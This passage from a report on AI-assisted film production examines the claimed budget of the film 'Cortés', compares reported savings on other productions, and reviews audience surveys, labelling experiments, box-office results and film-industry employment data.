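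The percentage saving is high whichever film is used for comparison, because $10 million is very little for an epic. The dollar saving varies more. It is $240 million against *The Odyssey* but only about $55 million against *Conquistador*, the only film in the table that someone planned to make from a Kazan script about Cortés.

The change from two films to one could also have inflated the comparison. The article does not specify whether the $250 million estimate was for the original 200 minutes. If it was, a 120-minute film would cost $150 million at the same rate per minute, and the companies would be claiming credit for $100 million saved by making a shorter film.

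A rough calculation suggests that *Cortés* could be made for less than $10 million, though the budget would be tight. If 35 people worked on it for 40 weeks at $2,500 a week each (again, these are invented numbers), they would cost $3.5 million. That would leave $6.5 million for Banderas, the other actors, the screenplay, the studios in Paris, the filming in Spain and the music. Computing should be a small expense, even with thousands of discarded takes. But 500 extras for 20 days, at the $200 a day each assumed earlier, would cost $2 million, a fifth of the whole budget, so the producers could not afford many real crowds.

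The count of 30 to 40 people is probably incomplete. A shoot needs people for camera, lighting, sound, costumes, make-up and props, and the *Cortés* team has been working in two countries. It is unclear whether the figure includes actors, drivers and local staff in Spain, or the people who finish the images and sound afterwards. It very likely excludes the engineers who build PAI. Utopai can reasonably spread their salaries over many films and outside customers, but they are still a cost, and a rival without such software could not make the film at the same price.

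A budget can leave out fees in a similar way. If a star accepts a small payment in advance and a share of the profits later, the production budget falls but the film's overall cost does not. Banderas's terms are private, so this is only a possibility. Production budgets also normally exclude marketing, and advertising a wide cinema release can easily cost more than $10 million.

The reported presales also make the cost figure look odd. Forbes put the possible income from *Cortés* and *Space Nation* at up to $110 million. If half of that belonged to *Cortés*, distributors would have agreed to pay $55 million for a film that cost less than $10 million. This could happen, since distributors pay based on what they expect to earn, not what the producer spent. But the companies would then have covered their costs more than five times over before the release, and buyers who had not yet signed would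 have good reason to bargain harder.

On balance, $10 million is more believable as the cost of the effects, or as a cash budget that leaves out software development and later payments, than as the full cost of a two-hour epic with a film star.

### Savings reported by other productions

Xavier Gens, who directed *Under Paris*, a 2024 Netflix film about a shark in the Seine, has given one of the more useful estimates because he knows what the ordinary method cost him. He told Reuters that with today's AI he could finish the film in three months instead of a year and spend €2 million on effects instead of €4 million, according to Netflix Junkie's *Cannes Film Festival*. The saving is hypothetical, since he has not remade the film. Halving the $100 million effects budget in the example above would bring the film's total from $250 million down to $200 million, a cut of 20 per cent, which is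 far less than 96 per cent.

Netflix's claim for *The Eternaut* sounds closer to Utopai's, but it covers only the sequence of a building collapsing. Ted Sarandos said the team had completed it ten times faster than it could have with conventional effects tools. That comparison relies on an estimate, because nobody made the sequence twice. He also did not publish what it cost. If a sequence took three days instead of thirty, the effects team would save 27 days of work, but filming the rest of the series would take just as long.

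*House of David*, Amazon's series about the biblical king, resembles *Cortés* more, because it puts filmed actors into an ancient war. Its creator, Jon Erwin, told Wired in 2025 that the second season contained more than 350 AI shots. A production can therefore use the technology repeatedly in a historical epic and get the result onto a major streaming service, but we can't work out from the number of shots how much money Amazon saved. A season of television has thousands of shots, so the crew must have made most of this one without AI.

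The boldest forecasts come from animation. In November 2023 Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded DreamWorks, predicted that within three years, a period that has just ended, a top animated film would need less than a tenth of the labour it used to take. People often repeat this as a tenth of the budget. His forecast doesn't apply directly to *Cortés*. Artists make nearly everything on screen in an animated film, so software that draws can affect most of the budget, but *Cortés* also has to pay for actors on a set.

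The makers of another AI-assisted film, the animated feature *Critterz*, announced in September 2025 that it would have a budget of under $30 million and take about nine months, compared with the more usual three years. AGC Studios promoted it at the Cannes film market as the first mainstream animated family film made with AI assistance throughout its production, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is going Hollywood with ‘Critterz’*. AGC's chairman, Stuart Ford, told Screen Daily that it showed AI could fit into production "without replacing artistry". Ford is selling the film and one of its producers works for OpenAI, so neither the budget figure nor the praise comes from an independent source.

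About 30 contributors to *Critterz* share its profits, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. That is close to the 30 to 40 people in the claim about *Cortés*, and it is an example of a budget that defers part of the crew's pay. But *Critterz* also makes the *Cortés* figure harder to believe, because it was to cost up to three times as much even though it is animated and needs no costumed star or location shoot.

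An even cheaper film, *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict*, came out in 2024 on a budget of $405. AFP described it as widely considered the first AI animated feature. A feature can cost that little when the film-maker pays hardly anyone, but this doesn't mean AI can make a Hollywood film for $405. Comparing budgets means little unless the films are of similar quality.

A finished live-action feature with a published budget would be better evidence, but no outsider seems to have verified savings on any AI-assisted feature released in 2026. Proyas's *Heaven* has the same weakness as *Cortés*. Ruimy (2026) reported in *Alex Proyas to Direct 'Heaven' With AI-Driven Tools* that the science-fiction satire would have cost $80 million to $100 million to make conventionally and that no studio would fund it. Because nobody made that version, the estimate can't be checked against an actual cost.

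Proyas's films may eventually allow a fairer comparison. He spent about $140 million on armies and ancient cities in *Gods of Egypt*, and he is now making two ambitious films with AI. If Ex Machina and Utopai publish full accounts for either of them, including the software and any deferred pay, outsiders could compare its cost with that of *Gods of Egypt*.

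## Audience and employment evidence up to late 2026

Low costs will help *Cortés* only if people want to see it. In surveys, most Americans accept AI in visual effects but reject it in acting roles, which is good news for *Cortés* because it puts a human star in a generated city. But surveys are a poor guide to ticket sales, and few AI-assisted films have reached cinemas.

### What people say in surveys

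In November 2025, the research firm NRG surveyed 3,500 American entertainment consumers aged 13 to 64 for NRG and TheWrap's *2026 In the Frame* (2026). It asked whether learning that AI had created part of a film would make them more or less interested in it. Twenty-eight per cent said they would be more interested and 36 per cent less. Another 36 per cent chose "No impact / No interest anyway", which combines people who don't care about the use of AI with people who wouldn't have been interested in the film anyway.

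The figures are more useful when the questions are about particular uses. YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025) reports an online poll of 1,106 adult US citizens on a similar list of uses, conducted on 2–5 October 2025 with a margin of error of 4 points. The table gives the share who found each use acceptable, then the share who found it unacceptable. The rest were unsure.

| Use of AI in a film | NRG | YouGov |
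|---|---:|---:|
| Special or visual effects | 62% / 26% | 61% / 21% |
| Extras in crowd scenes | 51% / 36% | not asked |
| Costumes, sets or props | 50% / 37% | not asked |
| Making an actor look younger | 42% / 44% | 38% / 40% |
| Bringing back a dead performer | 35% / 51% | 18% / 59% |
| Writing the script | 29% / 58% | 25% / 57% |
| Playing a human character | 24% / 64% | 18% / 65% |

The two polls mostly agree, although they covered different age groups. They differ widely on dead performers, probably because NRG asked only about copying a voice while YouGov asked about re-creating the actor. YouGov ran its poll about a week after the dispute over Tilly Norwood began, which might have hardened opinions on AI performers, but NRG got much the same answers a month later.

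For *Cortés*, the results are encouraging on effects and lukewarm on crowds and sets, but these categories overlap. An artist who fills a square in Tenochtitlan with generated warriors is creating both a visual effect and AI extras. The result on age could also matter, because Banderas is about thirty years older than Cortés was when he sailed. The producers have not announced any plan to make Banderas look younger. If they did so with AI, they would be moving from a use that most people accept to one that divides them evenly.

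Many people who call AI visual effects acceptable probably just tolerate them. *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026), by the research firm Luminate, found that Americans who were comfortable with AI in visual effects outnumbered those who were uncomfortable by only 10 percentage points. The equivalent gap for acceptability was 36 points in NRG's survey and 40 in YouGov's. About a third of Luminate's respondents were indifferent, an option the other two surveys did not offer.

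In YouGov's poll, 74 per cent of people aged 65 and over accepted AI effects, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. But in Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026), people aged 55 and over were the least interested in watching or playing AI-assisted entertainment. These results are compatible, because a person can accept AI effects without wanting to watch a film that uses them.

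The same Luminate survey found that teenagers aged 13 to 17 had a net positive interest in every kind of AI-assisted entertainment. Their net interest in films and series with AI-written scripts was 58 points higher than that of people aged 18 to 24. That is a huge gap between neighbouring age groups, and another survey should confirm it before anyone plans a release around it. Фильм Про's *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»* reports NRG figures from November 2026 showing that almost two-thirds of Generation Z reject AI-made main characters. The figure for all ages was about the same a year earlier, at 64 per cent, so Generation Z does not stand out on this question.

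### Experiments with labels

Survey respondents imagine how they would react. In a labelling experiment, researchers show two groups the same work, tell one group that AI made it, and compare the ratings. Because the work is the same, any difference must come from the label.

In the experiment closest to film-making, Crosby and McKenzie (2025), in *The reel deal?*, had 500 Americans rate AI-written film pitches, each with a synopsis, a director and a cast. The researchers explained in ScreenHub's *Generative AI use won’t stop films from winning an Oscar* that half of the participants knew the ideas came from AI. The two groups expected to enjoy the films about equally and were about equally likely to watch them.

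This result seems to conflict with the polls, in which most people found AI scripts unacceptable. However, it concerns pitches rather than finished films, and the pitches were for films with human directors and stars. It suggests that viewers will accept a film based on an AI-generated idea, but it is weaker evidence that they will accept a feature-length film made of AI-generated images.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, used finished works, though these were short stories. Their 254 participants did not reliably enjoy a story less, or find it less creative, when its label named AI as the author. But the label strongly affected how much effort they thought the story had taken. They guessed that a story with a human label had taken about two and a half hours to write, and that one with an AI label had taken far less. Participants who thought a story had taken more effort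 also tended to enjoy it more.

That last result is a correlation, but it is relevant to marketing *Cortés*. The claim that the film had a tiny crew and budget may please investors but put off viewers. Marketing based on Cecilia Shen's account of hand-drawn storyboards and discarded takes would probably sell more tickets.

Other experiments have found a clear penalty. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which readers judged writing more harshly if they believed AI had produced it, a bias that was very hard to remove. Music Business Worldwide reports in *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* that the label reduced engagement even when a person had composed the piece. The penalty may be real but too small for an experiment with 254 people to detect reliably.

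Reality Bending, a psychology research site, describes a planned study that would directly test how an AI label affects viewers' responses to film. Participants will watch silent clips shot by human film-makers, some of them labelled as AI-generated, and rate each clip's beauty and emotional force. The researchers will compare ordinary viewers with media professionals. One limitation is that silent clips have no story to make viewers forget the label.

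### Whether viewers can tell

A label matters less if viewers can recognise AI footage without one. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) asked 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video to identify which of 36 silent clips were real and which were AI-generated. Half were real. Participants could replay each clip as often as they liked, and they were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

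Viewers recognised 79 per cent of the clips that a model had animated from a still picture, but only 43 per cent of those generated from text. In the film-style scenes, they recognised 55 per cent of the text-generated clips.

The result most relevant to *Cortés* concerns outpainting, in which a model extends real footage beyond the edges of the frame. This resembles a hybrid production because the model has to match its additions to real footage. Viewers spotted outpainting in only 32 per cent of judgments on historical scenes and otherwise took the extended picture for real footage. The figure comes from two clips, and the designers had chosen their best attempts, so it is an upper estimate of how convincing the method is.

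Participants in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues called 36 per cent of the real clips AI and 57 per cent of the AI clips AI. Overall, they answered "AI" about 47 per cent of the time, when the correct share was 50 per cent. These averages run slightly against the researchers' conclusion that people tend to assume a video is synthetic. Participants were suspicious mainly of real landscapes, which they called AI more than half the time.

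The clips lasted 8 to 12 seconds, and a feature gives viewers many more chances to notice something. Suppose a film has 150 shots with AI in them and a viewer has a 2 per cent chance of spotting the AI in each. The chance of spotting at least one is then 95 per cent. (This treats the shots as independent, which is generous to nobody in particular, since a viewer who has noticed one will start looking for others.)

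In August 2026, a 22-year-old watching Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* thought an animated segment looked wrong, realised that it was generative AI and found it "really off-putting", according to *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026). Roth admitted that some scenes used the technology, and social media users attacked him for it.

### How AI-assisted films have sold

The best comparison for *Cortés* so far is *Young Washington*, a historical drama with human actors and large battles. Its director, Jon Erwin, also made *House of David*. He defended the use of AI the day after some of the first criticism appeared, saying it had kept the production "safe" and "affordable" (D'Silva, 2026, *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director*).

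*Young Washington* took an estimated $20.8 million over the Fourth of July weekend and came third, according to Faith Talk 590's *‘Young Washington’ Shocks Hollywood with Top 3 Finish*. It played in 2,700 cinemas, over a thousand fewer than either of the films ahead of it. The opening roughly equalled its $20 million production budget, a figure from The American Spectator's *Another Nail in the Hollywood Coffin*. That was a strong start, but cinemas keep around half the ticket price, so the producers had not yet earned their money back.

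Some viewers evidently noticed the AI. The reviewer for Awards Radar (2026) found the battle sequences decent but "marred by" what looked like very noticeable generative AI, and thought the film mediocre for other reasons too. Other critics liked it better. The opening shows that visible AI does not necessarily make a historical film fail, but not that the AI did no harm, because nobody can know what the film would have earned without it. America's 250th birthday was also a nearly ideal date for a patriotic film about George Washington. *Cortés* will not have that advantage, and its hero is much less popular than Washington.

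Films with no human performance have done worse. *Sanxingdui: Future Past* was the first fully AI-generated feature to open in Chinese cinemas. Ganglani (2026) reported in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* that it had earned about $180,000 by 26 October 2026 against a budget of $1.5 million. After 11 days it had earned $253,000 and was forecast to earn less than a third of its cost in total, Lang (2026) reported in *China’s First AI Feature Earns Just $253,000 In 11 Days*. An executive at the producer, Bona Film Group, conceded that the reception was lukewarm but called the film an important experiment.

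This fits the polls, since 63 per cent of YouGov's respondents found a film without human actors or writers unacceptable. But those respondents were American, and Chinese viewers watch plenty of AI-generated microdramas (series with episodes of a minute or two) on their phones. They may not have thought this film worth a cinema ticket. Many cheap films without stars fail, whether people or AI made the images.

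*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science-fiction film by Zack London in which AI generated every image, has just opened in a Los Angeles cinema, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026). Its release will test American audiences' interest in such films. *Sanxingdui* reached cinemas six weeks earlier, so the headline's "first-ever" can be true only of the United States.

Amazon announced that 22 million people had watched the first season of the television series *House of David* within 17 days. That season had fewer AI shots than the second, and most viewers probably did not know it had any.

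### Why dislike and ticket sales diverge

Viewers often do not know that a film used AI. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2022) used a tool from Runway to automate rotoscoping, which is tracing a figure in footage so that artists can separate it from its background. The film largely escaped criticism for this, and Duke University suggests this was partly because it came out months before ChatGPT made the public think about generative AI. Its co-director Daniel Kwan later helped found the Creators Coalition on AI, which is consistent with the film's use of the tool because the tool traced pictures that people had filmed.

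Research on still pictures has found the same thing on a larger scale. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), which drew on 11,123 people, found that even the participants most hostile to AI art chose AI-made pictures as their favourites 47 per cent of the time, often believing that a person had made them. People tended to credit the works they liked to humans, whatever the source, so someone can sincerely dislike AI art and keep choosing it. It is unclear whether the liking or the belief comes first, because people may like a picture more after deciding that a human made it.

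Disclosure could close this gap. In a survey described in Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, more than 62 per cent of respondents said they would like their favourite work of art less if they learned that AI had made it without any human help. In a Hub Entertainment Research survey cited in Luminate's *Consumers Prefer to Know When Gen AI Is Used* (2026), 72 per cent of Americans thought companies should always disclose AI in a film or series, and another 21 per cent wanted to know about major uses. *Cortés* has already been publicised as AI-assisted, whatever its credits disclose, so it is a better test of the stated dislike than *Everything Everywhere All at Once* was.

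A film also needs to attract only a small fraction of the population that a survey measures. At $12 a ticket, the opening weekend of *Young Washington* amounted to about 1.7 million admissions, equal to 0.5 per cent of Americans. If 36 per cent of the public would rather avoid a film with AI in it, more than 200 million people remain. The objectors matter more if they go to the cinema often, which the averages do not show.

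Finally, a poll question about AI prompts people to think about AI. When they choose a film, they are more likely to think about the star, the story, the price and what their friends want to see. A poll can therefore record people's principles accurately but still be a poor predictor of which films they watch.

### Film jobs were falling before AI video arrived

In NRG's survey of Americans, 52 per cent expected AI to harm human actors, more than twice the share who expected it to help them. Forty-nine per cent expected it to destroy jobs in entertainment.

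Film and television employment in Los Angeles County fell by 30 per cent in two years, from about 142,000 people at the end of 2022 to about 100,000 at the end of 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Generative video can explain very little of that fall, because OpenAI did not release Sora to the public until December 2024.

Counts of filming days point to the strikes and their aftermath as causes of the decline. FilmLA, the office that issues film permits in the Los Angeles area, recorded 36,792 days of location shooting in 2022 and 24,873 in 2023, the year of the strikes. The total kept falling after the strikes ended, to 23,480 in 2024 and 19,694 in 2025. About 70 per cent of the decline from 2022 to 2025 came in 2023. AI could account for some of the fall in 2025, but so could that January's fires and tax incentives elsewhere.

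Studios were also ordering fewer series. The television channel FX counted 599 American scripted series in 2022 and 516 in 2023. Streaming services had spent heavily to win subscribers and were now under pressure to make a profit. The Writers Guild of America West found 42 per cent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before. AI is an unlikely cause, because the writers were on strike for almost five months and their new contract discouraged AI-written drafts.

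When a production moves from California to London or Budapest, job figures for Los Angeles fall even though a crew elsewhere is working. Mergers often eliminate duplicate office jobs, and they hurt set workers later if the merged company orders fewer films. After Skydance took over Paramount in August 2025, the new company set out to cut about 2,000 American jobs.

AI should affect employment first in visual effects, the part of the business with the poorest data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics groups effects companies with other post-production firms, and its count of special-effects artists includes animators who work on games and advertising.

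The biggest recent loss in visual effects had causes other than AI. Technicolor, which owned the effects houses MPC and The Mill and employed more than 10,000 people worldwide, collapsed in February 2025. Its management blamed the slow recovery from the pandemic, an expensive separation from its former parent company and a shortage of orders after the writers' strike. Effects companies often bid a fixed price for a film and cover the cost of changes themselves, so a few months without work can put one out of business. AI may still have made it harder for artists who lost jobs at MPC to find new ones.

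### The 2024 forecast

In January 2024 the consultancy CVL Economics published the most widely quoted forecast of job losses. The firm estimated that by 2026 AI would lead companies to merge, replace or eliminate about 118,500 American jobs in film, television and animation, or 21.4 per cent of the total. The Animation Guild and three other groups representing artists commissioned the forecast, which drew on a survey of 300 managers and executives. Three-quarters of them said AI had already helped their division cut or combine jobs.

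The forecast's date has arrived, but it is hard to tell whether the forecast was right. Los Angeles County alone lost about 42,000 film jobs in the two years to the end of 2024, over a third of CVL's national figure. Many of those jobs had gone before CVL published the forecast, for the reasons above, so the losses alone don't show that it was coming true. The forecast also included jobs that companies would combine with others, which a count of employees captures only in part.

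The weakest point of CVL's forecast was its reliance on managers, who knew their own plans but in late 2023 were guessing what video software would be able to do in 2026. The software improved enormously, but studios adopted it slowly because of copyright worries and union talks. CVL was probably right about which tasks were exposed but too confident about the date.

### More films or smaller crews

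*Young Washington* is now the best example for the hopeful view that cheaper films lead to more films. Erwin credited AI with keeping it affordable, it opened well, and a sequel called *1776* was in the works by the end of its opening weekend. If neither film would have been made without AI, crews have gained work on two films, even if each crew was smaller than it would once have been.

Xavier Gens's estimate for *Under Paris* supports the pessimistic view that studios will make the same films with fewer people. Netflix paid for that film without AI, and cheaper effects would not necessarily have led it to pay for another.

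AI can reduce the work needed for each film while increasing the number of films made, and total employment figures cannot separate these effects. They could be separated by tracking how many features and episodes companies finish each year, by budget size, and how many paid hours each one takes. The pessimistic view is right if hours per production and total hours both fall while output stays flat, and the optimistic view is right if output rises fast enough to increase total hours.

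A study would need those hours broken down by trade to separate the effect of AI from other causes. If studios order a quarter fewer films, drivers, make-up artists and rotoscoping artists should each lose about a quarter of their work. If rotoscoping artists lose half, there must be another cause. It might be AI, or studios might be sending the work to contractors in India, where much of it already goes, so the study would also have to record where people did the work. A rise in hours for people who run AI tools would not help a set carpenter much unless the carpenter could get one of those jobs.

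Employers pay into American film crews' union pension and health plans according to the hours each person works, so the plans' existing records could show which trades are losing work and how fast. But most visual-effects artists in the United States have no union contract, so a researcher would need the effects companies' payroll records to track their work.
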